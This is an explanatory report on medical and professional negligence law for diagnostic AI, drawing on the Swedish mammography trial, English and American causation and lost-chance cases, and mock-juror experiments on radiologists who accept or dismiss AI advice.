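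This is a good objection to replacing those radiologists with the program, but a weaker one to asking them to look at its output, because the comparison is then between the same radiologist with and without help. A program that is worse overall can still detect a tumour that an excellent radiologist has overlooked. In one study that Berz cites, groups that combined people and AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than either did alone, because people and AI made different errors. In another test of the mammography program, the radiologists found 86% of cancers with its help and 83% without it. With its help, they also raised fewer false alarms and took no longer over each case.

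Some doctors may still gain too little from a tool to justify its cost. In the earlier example, a $20 tool cost $35 per use, including the cost of handling false alarms, and prevented $50 of expected harm. If it prevented only half as much harm when used by a particularly good radiologist, the benefit would be $25, which is less than the cost, and the Hand formula would not require its use. But the radiologist would need evidence of this, such as an audit of past readings. Doctors seldom know how often they miss tumours, because the mistakes may take years to come to light. Without such evidence, a reasonable doctor would have little basis for assuming that the tool would help them less than average.

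A diagnostic tool may help most patients but work less well for racial minorities or people with rare conditions because its training data included few of them. A doctor who knows that a tool is less reliable for the patient's group has a good reason to rely on other methods. According to Berz, a doctor who uses the tool anyway may have to tell the patient about the extra risk.

### Why it is safest to use AI for confirmation

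Under current American law, a doctor who consults AI has little reason to follow unusual advice. Law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen illustrate this with a patient who has chronic migraines. The standard treatment is an old drug with moderate side effects. A new drug might work much better but can have severe side effects, and doctors do not normally use it for migraine. An AI system recommends one of the two drugs, rightly or wrongly, and the doctor either follows or rejects the advice.

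| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Patient receives | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | Right | Follows | Old drug | Recovers | No |
| Old drug | Right | Rejects | New drug | Injured | Yes |
| Old drug | Wrong | Follows | Old drug | Injured | No |
| Old drug | Wrong | Rejects | New drug | Recovers | No |
| New drug | Right | Follows | New drug | Recovers | No |
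| New drug | Right | Rejects | Old drug | Injured | No |
| New drug | Wrong | Follows | New drug | Injured | Yes |
| New drug | Wrong | Rejects | Old drug | Recovers | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both the patient received the new drug. The AI's recommendation does not affect liability. The doctor is therefore safest following the AI's advice when it supports standard treatment and ignoring it otherwise. The AI may still help by reminding a busy doctor of the standard treatment. But patients miss out on advice that is better than current practice, such as when the AI correctly recommends the new drug and the doctor rejects it.

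That result would change if following the AI became part of the standard of care. The three professors think this unlikely in the near future because many American courts protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts, even if the practice is outdated. For the same reason, they doubt that doctors will soon defer to AI so much that they lose their skills. Froomkin and colleagues read the rule more narrowly, as protecting doctors when experts genuinely disagree about which method is better, but generally not a minority that refuses to modernise despite clear evidence. On their reading, strong trial results could create a duty to use AI while many doctors still worked without it.

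If a radiologist runs diagnostic AI and dismisses a correct warning, the hospital's records may show exactly what the software found, whereas a patient whose radiologist never ran it has to reconstruct what it would have found. A radiologist worried about liability would therefore still have a reason not to use the software, even under a respectable-minority rule that protected both choices equally.

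### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence for testing these arguments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared screening with AI against the usual Swedish method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read a scan and also helped them detect cancers.

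Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether AI made this rate unacceptably worse, and it did not.

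These two results measure different things. The 80.5% and 73.8% are the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that most of the improvement came from finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening instead of 5.0. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the panel thinks most of them mattered because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Neither result shows how many lives the software would save, which a court would want to know before valuing the benefit.

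Whether the trial meets Froomkin and colleagues' definition of superiority depends on the measure. Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of cancers with the same specificity, but the fall in missed cancers could have been due to chance. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so the burden of using it might be small or even negative. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so any duty it supports would be to combine the two, not to defer to the machine. That duty would fall most naturally on the screening programme, because an individual radiologist cannot decide how many colleagues read each scan. In places where one radiologist usually reads each scan, a court would also need evidence that AI improves on a single reading.

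For Berz, the trial is good evidence for an institution to consider, but not an endorsement. Gommers and colleagues conclude only that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". The European panel goes further, saying that the results confirm a role for AI in the future of screening, but it does not say that programmes must adopt it. The trial helps with transparency by reporting results for different groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, for example, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. Under Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a programme that used two radiologists would probably still be protected, and one that switched to AI would have a much better defence than before.

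The date of a programme's decision would also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so a programme could sensibly have waited. Waiting became harder to justify after the full results appeared in January 2026. But by then the software had been in the trial for more than four years, and a programme deciding whether to buy a newer version could reasonably ask whether the results still applied.

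### Hospitals and unequal access

Most doctors cannot buy, test and install diagnostic software themselves. If a hospital does not supply it, the doctor would have a good explanation for not using it, even under Berz's strictest duty, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital. The capnograph case, *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center*, shows that an American hospital can be negligent for failing to supply equipment. Hospitals are also generally liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient who reasonably believed that such a doctor worked for the hospital may still be able to sue the hospital.

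In England, an NHS trust owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot pass to anyone else. Clyde & Co reports that the taskforce applied this duty to AI diagnostic tools, so a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming defective software. The trust might recover its losses from the developer if it has a suitable contract. It must also choose appropriate tools and train the staff who use them. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a trust cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, which is not a legal person, but it can be for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

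A hospital could therefore face a claim for rejecting a good tool or for adopting a bad one. How much testing it must do is unclear. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals left open whether a hospital had to investigate the safety of the devices it used. The court worried that hospitals might repeat the regulator's work with data from far fewer patients. AI makes local testing more useful, because a nationally approved program that works well in one hospital may still do badly with another's scanners and patients.

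On top of such testing, the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them legally required, according to Berz. A large teaching hospital can spread that work over many thousands more patients than a small clinic can. In Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025), David Simon also raises the problem that local resources limit what some doctors can adopt.

American courts take a provider's resources into account even when they apply a national standard. Froomkin and colleagues think small providers will have less of an excuse for lacking AI than for lacking a scanner, because a clinic can send its images to a program running elsewhere. In 2018, American regulators approved a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist to interpret the images. A clinic with no eye doctor could use it to test patients who previously had to travel. If the clinic could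 not afford the system, reasonable care might still require it to refer patients elsewhere, as the family doctor in *Marriott* should have done.

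## Proving that AI would have prevented the harm

A hospital that carelessly fails to supply diagnostic AI, or a radiologist who carelessly fails to run it, must compensate the patient only if the software would probably have changed the outcome. Clyde & Co point out that this can be hard to prove if nobody can recreate what the software would have produced.

The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. A court treats anything more likely than not as certain, so a 51% chance that the software would have saved the patient brings full damages and a 49% chance brings nothing. The court also assumes that the radiologist would have responded to the software's mark with reasonable care, so he cannot avoid liability by claiming that he would have ignored a mark that any competent colleague would have followed up. But if the software also marks harmless spots on most scans, a competent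 radiologist might well have dismissed this one too. The most unusual difficulty with AI is proving that the software would have marked the tumour.

### What the Swedish figures can prove

Suppose a court took the detection rates that Gommers and colleagues found in the Swedish mammography trial, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, as the chance that each method would find a given cancer. Ordinary reading would then miss 26.2 of every 100 cancers. If AI finds every cancer that ordinary reading finds, it also finds 6.7 of the 26.2 that ordinary reading misses. The patient's cancer is one of those 26.2, so the chance that AI would have found it is 6.7 ÷ 26.2, or about 26%, and on these figures alone she would lose her case.

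However, AI might miss some cancers that ordinary reading finds, for example because the software sends a scan to one radiologist instead of two. To reach the same 80.5%, it must then catch more of the cancers that ordinary reading misses. If it misses 3 points that ordinary reading finds, it must catch 9.7 of the 26.2 that ordinary reading misses, or 37%. If it misses 6.4 points, it must catch half. At the extreme, it could miss 19.5 points and catch all 26.2. The averages are therefore consistent with AI catching anywhere from 26% to 100% of the cancers that ordinary reading misses, and the patient's case gets stronger as the AI misses more of the cancers that radiologists find unaided. To get to half, she would need it to miss about 9% of them, which seems a lot when radiologists still looked at every scan.

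This is only an illustration, because the trial's two groups were different women, so nobody knows which cancers the other method would have found. The percentages are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 76.4% to 84.2% with AI and 68.9% to 78.3% without it. A study in which radiologists read the same scans both ways would show how many of the cancers missed without AI would be found with it.

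The trial's 12% fall in interval cancers is even less helpful to the patient. If AI prevented some interval cancers and caused none, it would have spared about one in eight of the women who would otherwise have had one. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and even a 35% fall is well short of half.

For the patient to win on averages alone, AI would have to halve the number of missed cancers, which means finding at least 87% of all cancers. But under the Hand formula, a tool that costs $35 per use and prevents $50 of expected harm is worth using even if it catches only a quarter of the missed tumours. If patients had only averages to rely on, a hospital could therefore be negligent every day for lacking the tool and never pay damages. *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (Simons, 2023) describes a similar "pocket of legal immunity" for doctors whose delays in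 diagnosis increase a patient's risk of death by too little to prove causation.

### Statistics about other people

English judges have considered a similar test for drugs and toxic substances. Under it, negligence that more than doubles a risk probably caused any particular injury, because most of the injuries would not have happened without it. According to Berz, the High Court discussed this test in *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury. In the Swedish trial, reading scans without AI raised the chance of missing a cancer by only about a third, from 19.5% to 26.2%.

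Even a doubled risk might not be enough to prove causation. *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) concerned mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Lord Phillips said that data linking exposure to the disease was "not a satisfactory basis" for finding causation while science could not explain how the disease arises. Berz takes the two cases as a warning against using AI's average performance to decide what would have happened to one patient.

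Other judges are more willing to use statistics. In the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Nicholls accepted that figures about other patients cannot show how the claimant would have responded, but thought it wrong to reject them for that reason. Their value depends on how many patients they cover, how closely those patients resemble the claimant and how recent the figures are. Recency matters for AI because a trial that enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 may reveal little about software that a hospital should have been using in 2026.

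The caution in *Sienkiewicz* is easier to justify for asbestos than for scans, because nobody can repeat a worker's exposure to see whether the disease develops again. But an expert can run the software on a patient's scan if the hospital still has it.

### Running the software on the old scan

According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence through experiments. If the software marks the tumour on the original images, the patient has much better evidence than a 26% average. The rule against hindsight does not prevent such experiments, because it applies to what the defendant should have done, not to what would have happened next.

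The expert must use the version of the software that a reasonable hospital would have had at the time, with the settings it would have used. A newer version may find a tumour that the old one would have missed. If the newer version also misses it, that is fairly strong evidence against the patient, although updates sometimes make software worse on particular images. The vendor may no longer have the old version or may refuse to supply it.

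If the hospital never bought any software, the parties may also disagree about which product to test. Suppose three products were reasonable choices and only two of them mark the tumour. The hospital will say it would have bought the third. Its budget, its existing suppliers and the choices of similar hospitals might show whether that is true.

Hindsight can still bias the test. An expert who knows where the tumour is can adjust the software's sensitivity until a mark appears there, and a radiologist who knows the diagnosis will take that mark seriously. A fairer test would mix the scan with hundreds of others, fix the settings in advance and ask radiologists who do not know the outcome what they would do about each mark. Some AI systems give different answers to the same input. If an expert ran such a system 100 times and it found the tumour in 70 of them, the patient would have shown that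 detection was likely.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) sees a procedural difficulty with AI evidence in general. An AI diagnosis resembles expert opinion, but English rules on expert evidence assume that the expert is a person. This should matter less for a rerun, because the patient's tumour is already known and she needs only to show what the software would have displayed. A human expert can testify about how the test was done.

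If nobody can rerun the software, the type of tumour may help show whether AI would have detected it. Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial would therefore be of little use to a patient with an in-situ cancer. Data on similar patients can also help, but less than it may appear, because AI may add more detections in a group where ordinary reading also misses more cancers. Suppose AI raised detection from 60% to 70% in one group of women, a larger gain than the trial's average. Ordinary reading would have missed 40% of their cancers. If AI still found every cancer that ordinary reading found, it would also have found 10 of every 40 missed cancers, or 25%, which is no better than the 26% for all women.

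If the tumour was obvious on the old scan, the patient may not need an argument about AI, because she can say that a competent radiologist would have seen it unaided. She needs the argument most when the tumour was faint, but then the software is also more likely to have missed it.

### When records are missing

Courts can make allowances when the defendant is responsible for a gap in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not measured noise at work, although the law required it to. The Court of Appeal therefore viewed the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would consider the same approach if a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs, or a professional should have written down a decision about whether to trust its output.

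This inference depends on a duty to keep the record. Berz contrasts *Keefe* with *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), in which the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But a missed tumour may not be discovered for a year or more, and by then a hospital may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another rule required it to keep medical records for longer.

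A hospital that never ran the software has no log of its results. The patient could compare the hospital with the employer in *Keefe*, since its failure to run the software is why nobody knows what the software would have shown. But Lord Hoffmann said in *Gregg v. Scott* that the burden of proof stays with the patient even if proof is impossible because nobody examined her at the time. *Keefe* allows a judge to weigh the available evidence more generously, but does not reverse that burden. It might settle a doubt about which product the hospital would have bought, but it is unlikely to turn a 26% chance into proof on the balance of probabilities. *Keefe* would help more if the hospital had wrongly destroyed the scan, because the patient could no longer test it.

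### Compensation for a lost chance

The patient may have been likely to die even if the software had found the tumour. In *Gregg v. Scott*, a doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. Because his chance was below half even before the delay, he could not prove that he would have been cured without it. He instead asked for compensation for the reduced chance, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused by three votes to two.

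Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the outcome of a disease has definite causes, even if doctors do not know them, and that the law deals with this ignorance through the burden of proof. He also thought Parliament should decide whether to allow damages for a lost chance of recovery, because the change would be large and would impose costs on insurers and the National Health Service. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. He pointed out that a client whose solicitor misses a court deadline can already get damages for the lost chance of winning.

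The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reached the opposite result in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Kimiyoshi Matsuyama died of stomach cancer after his doctor had failed for several years to order tests that would have revealed it. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began, and valued full damages for his death at $875,000. It awarded 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125. The court upheld this approach, but only for medical negligence. It did not relax the rules on causation, so the patient must still prove that the negligence probably reduced the chance of survival, but the reduction itself counts as the injury. Under *Loss of Chance* (2022), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, jurors subtract the patient's chance after the negligence from the chance before it. On Gregg's figures, that would give 17% of full damages.

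According to Simons, most American courts that have considered the question allow partial damages, while a significant minority allow none. Maryland is in the minority. Aziz (2026) describes a family there who lost their claim because the patient's chance of surviving cancer was 50% or lower at the time of the alleged negligence.

Simons thinks subtraction gives families too little if the patient has died. If a delay raises the risk of death from 30% to 45%, subtraction gives 15% of full damages. But the delay accounts for 15 of every 45 deaths, so Simons would award a third. The calculation from the Swedish trial likewise divides 6.7 by 26.2, because the court already knows that ordinary reading missed the cancer.

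An endoscopy would have confirmed or ruled out the doctor's diagnosis in *Matsuyama*, but diagnostic software might have missed the tumour. The case leaves open how a court should account for that possibility. A court could first require proof that the software would probably have found the tumour, and only then value the lost chance of survival. Or it could multiply the chance that the software would have found the tumour by the lost chance of survival. The table shows what the family of a patient who has died might recover, using the Massachusetts subtraction method.

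| Chance that AI would have found the tumour | Chance of survival if found early / after delay | England | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved likely | 70% / 30% | Full damages | Full damages |
| Proved likely | 42% / 25% | Nothing | 17% of full damages |
| 26% | 70% / 30% | Nothing | Nothing, or about 10% if the court multiplies |
| 26% | 42% / 25% | Nothing | Nothing, or about 4% if the court multiplies |

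English law has two other exceptions to but-for causation, but neither is likely to help. One applies when several wrongdoers together cause a harm that none of them can be shown to have caused alone. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of two plants that negligently discharge waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. A missed scan usually involves one careless omission and a disease, rather than several wrongdoers. The other exception, from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), helped workers who had inhaled asbestos at several jobs and could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead courts to depart from the usual causation test in a similar way, but Berz notes that the Supreme Court has since refused to extend *Fairchild* more broadly.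 An expert can also test what software does with a scan without understanding how it works.

Multiplying the chances would give hospitals a financial reason to adopt useful software even if no patient could prove that it would have found their tumour. But it would also make hospitals pay for tumours that the software would have missed, and courts would have to estimate the software's accuracy in every case.

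## How mock jurors judge doctors and AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor breached the standard of care, after hearing expert witnesses from both sides. Too few cases about medical AI have reached juries to show how jurors will react, so researchers describe an injured patient to members of the public, who act as mock jurors, and ask them whether the doctor acted reasonably.

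### Accepting or rejecting AI advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen read the law as making standard treatment a doctor's safest choice, whatever the AI recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether ordinary people would judge doctors that way. In March 2020 they surveyed about 2,000 American adults online. Each participant read a story about a doctor treating ovarian cancer in a hospital that routinely used an approved system called Oncology-AI. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 responses, having excluded the others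 mainly because participants had misunderstood the story.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They asked the laypeople to imagine being jurors and the doctors to imagine being medical experts in a lawsuit. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

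| AI recommends | Doctor | Patient receives | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

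The Americans surveyed in 2020 cared about both whether the treatment was standard and whether the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard treatment, they slightly preferred the doctor who followed its advice, the reverse of what Price, Gerke and Cohen's scheme implies.

This preference had almost disappeared among the Americans surveyed in 2023. The penalty for rejecting standard advice had also shrunk, from 1.90 points to 0.71. These results don't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but the comparison is rough because the later study worded its question differently.

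Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. Every doctor in these stories harmed the patient, so the AI's advice was good whenever the doctor rejected it and bad whenever the doctor accepted it. A juror who already knows that the AI was right will find it hard to follow the rule against hindsight.

The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. These doctors were more lenient than the laypeople and rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. English courts and the American restatement also rely heavily on medical opinion about what competent doctors do. If doctors elsewhere agree with the Germans, expert witnesses may be at least as favourable to AI as jurors are. But all 248 German doctors worked at four academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues caution that the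 doctors may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts.

### When AI finds what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and his colleagues asked mock jurors for a verdict instead of a rating. According to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as a verdict for the plaintiff (the patient or the patient's family).

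The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each story. Two versions disclosed an error rate for the AI. One gave a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality. The other gave a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of the scans the AI flagged had no abnormality. The table shows how many participants sided with the plaintiff.

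| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; false discovery rate 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was considerably more likely to lose when the AI had correctly flagged the scan, but an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist made no significant difference. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", which may partly explain the result. But a flag also gives a radiologist more reason to look again, and negligence law has always expected people to act on what they know. A properly instructed jury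 might therefore also be harsher on a radiologist who dismissed the flag. The experiment cannot separate this sensible reaction from an exaggerated faith in machines.

Telling mock jurors the AI's false discovery rate reduced the share who sided with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8% in the case of the missed brain bleed. In the lung cancer case, the share fell by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. Bernstein and his colleagues think that reminding jurors of the AI's mistakes makes them more forgiving of human ones.

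The jurors may have been too forgiving. If half of the flags are false alarms, the radiologist was dismissing an even chance of a brain bleed. Jurors who had assumed that the software was nearly always right had good reason to become more lenient when they learned this. But they treated the radiologist who had a warning about the same as the one who didn't, even though a warning that is right half the time is still much more reason to look again than no warning.

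The false omission rate is also easy to misread. It helped the defence in the brain-bleed case, perhaps because jurors assumed that a bleed missed by such accurate software must have been hard to see. But if only one scan in 100 contains a bleed, software that never flagged anything would also have a false omission rate of 1%. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures like these can greatly influence jurors. Lawyers on both sides therefore have good reason to choose them carefully.

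### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's working method affects the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an online experiment with 282 adults, again about a missed brain bleed. In the scenario, a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors needed to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that would make it worse. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

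In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people given the first version, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of the 140 given the second. That 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI.

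Both radiologists dismissed the same correct warning, so the 22-point difference comes from how carefully they seemed to have worked. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by adopting the second method, although Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, questions whether doctors can find the time. An extra reading would use some of the time AI is supposed to save. The experiment doesn't show whether two readings would protect a radiologist if the AI had missed the bleed too.

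### Doctors who did not use the tool

None of these experiments tests how jurors judge a radiologist who had AI available and chose not to use it. In the version of Bernstein's story without AI, participants had no reason to wonder why the radiologist had not used any. Tobia and colleagues state that their results do not apply to doctors who received no AI advice. To test whether jurors think doctors have a duty to use AI, researchers would have to tell some participants that the hospital had the software and that the radiologist chose not to run it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with modern AI.

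The closest evidence comes from two older studies of simpler decision aids. In *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) first asked 59 undergraduates about a doctor who made a correct or incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computerised aid. Using the aid made bad outcomes seem less bad and good ones less good. They then gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories that all ended badly. Participants found less fault with doctors who agreed with the aid, or who followed it against their own opinion, than with doctors who had no aid. They blamed a doctor who went against the aid about as much as one who had not used it.

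For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The doctor on trial had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis, with or without a score based on the patient's symptoms. Using the score had no effect on whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. But when jurors did find the doctor liable, they punished a doctor who had defied the score more harshly than one who had followed it.

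*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference summary of the project, reported usable answers from 655 of the 1,000 people who received the DVD. These mock jurors were significantly more likely to find a breach when the score indicated appendicitis and the doctor ignored it. The published paper's abstract does not mention this effect, so the finding is weak evidence about verdicts. In both accounts, jurors gave harsher punishments to doctors who defied the score.

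Neither study suggests that jurors treat failing to use an aid as worse than using one and ignoring it. But few people in 2006 would have expected a doctor to consult a computer. Jurors who now use AI themselves might be less understanding of a radiologist who didn't use it.

A doctor's legal risk depends on how often patients come to harm as well as on how jurors judge the harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Using the software could therefore lower a radiologist's risk even if jurors respond as Bernstein's figures suggest. Suppose a radiologist would miss 100 brain bleeds without AI, and the software would correctly flag 60 of them. If the radiologist acts on 50 of those flags and dismisses 10, 50 bleeds are still missed, including 40 that the software also missed. If every patient with a missed bleed sued, and the chance of losing each case equaled the share of participants who sided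 with the plaintiff, the radiologist would lose about 27 cases with the software (10 × 72.9% + 40 × 50%) and about 56 without it. The radiologist would lose more cases with the software only by dismissing about 50 or more of the 60 correct flags. In practice, patients might sue more often when the records show a dismissed warning, which would reduce the advantage.

### How verdicts could raise the standard

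The percentages in these experiments do not predict how often patients will win real trials. Bernstein's participants read a short story online, alone, without seeing the scan or hearing experts disagree about it. More than half sided with the plaintiff even when the story did not mention AI. Real juries seem harder to persuade, judging by the trial studies Peters reviewed. The differences between versions of a story are more informative, but they could also change at trial.

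Participants in the double-reading study received one legal instruction, that radiologists must use the care "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". At trial, a judge would explain much more, and experts would tell jurors what radiologists ordinarily do.

Discussion among jurors could strengthen or weaken the effect of AI. If each member of a randomly chosen jury of 12 had a 56.3% chance of favouring the patient, a majority would favour the patient at the start about 56% of the time. If each had a 72.9% chance, that would rise to about 92%. If the initial majority usually wins, a 17-point difference between individuals could therefore become a 36-point difference between juries. But one juror who knows about false alarms might also persuade the others, much as disclosing the error rate did in the brain-bleed case.

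Jurors apply the legal standard that the judge gives them. In states that still follow custom, that standard is what doctors ordinarily do, but jurors may assume that doctors ordinarily follow AI. When Tobia and colleagues asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision, the answers showed the same pattern as the ratings of reasonableness. If experts disagree about current practice, jurors who trust AI may believe the expert who says that competent radiologists act on its warnings, even if many do not yet.

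Such verdicts would not bind later courts, but they could change what doctors do. Most malpractice claims settle, and lawyers base settlements partly on what they think a jury would decide. An insurer that had to pay more to settle cases in which a radiologist dismissed an AI flag could ask hospitals to require a second reading, or a written reason, before radiologists dismiss one. The insurer that rewarded Massachusetts anaesthetists for using new monitors got results within six months. If hospitals adopted a second reading as quickly, experts could soon testify truthfully that it was customary. The standard of care would then have risen, perhaps without a trial, because insurers feared what jurors might decide.

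This pressure would probably fall on doctors first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a survey experiment in Romania, summarises other research with similar results, and notes that doctors more often blame developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which participants blamed institutions more when AI was involved in the harm. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

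In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would help a doctor who followed bad AI advice, but might not help one who dismissed a correct warning, because the AI would not have caused the harm. The association also wants AI companies to disclose data on how well their products perform. That could help the second doctor more, because the defence could show the jury the AI's error rate.

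## Lawyers and other professionals

A client who sues a solicitor for not using AI has to prove the same things as the patient with the missed tumour. But the client has usually lost only money, often the extra fees for work that software could have done more cheaply, so parts of the claim are easier to prove. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms is the most detailed guide to how English judges might treat such a claim.

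### The taskforce's statement

Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, set out the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's views in the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, and the taskforce warns readers not to rely on it in any particular case. But Mills & Reeve expect it to shape how judges think. The taskforce points out that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal Futures reports.

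Those earlier statements dealt with questions of law, such as whether a bitcoin can be property. Whether a solicitor should have used AI on a particular case is mostly a question of fact, so a judge could agree with everything the taskforce wrote and still decide for either side, depending on the expert witnesses.

The taskforce consulted on a draft between 14 January and 13 February 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, and kept its main conclusions. The draft already contained the test for failing to use AI and most of the warnings about careless use, judging by the summary in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Mills & Reeve think the final text puts more emphasis on investigating a system before using it and on checking what it produces.

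Most of the new material concerns other parts of the law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists additions on duties that an organisation cannot delegate, on harms with several causes, and on contributory negligence, which reduces the damages of claimants who were partly to blame. The taskforce's example is someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and a safer one exists. By the same reasoning, a company that acted on its adviser's AI-written report after noticing obvious mistakes might recover less.

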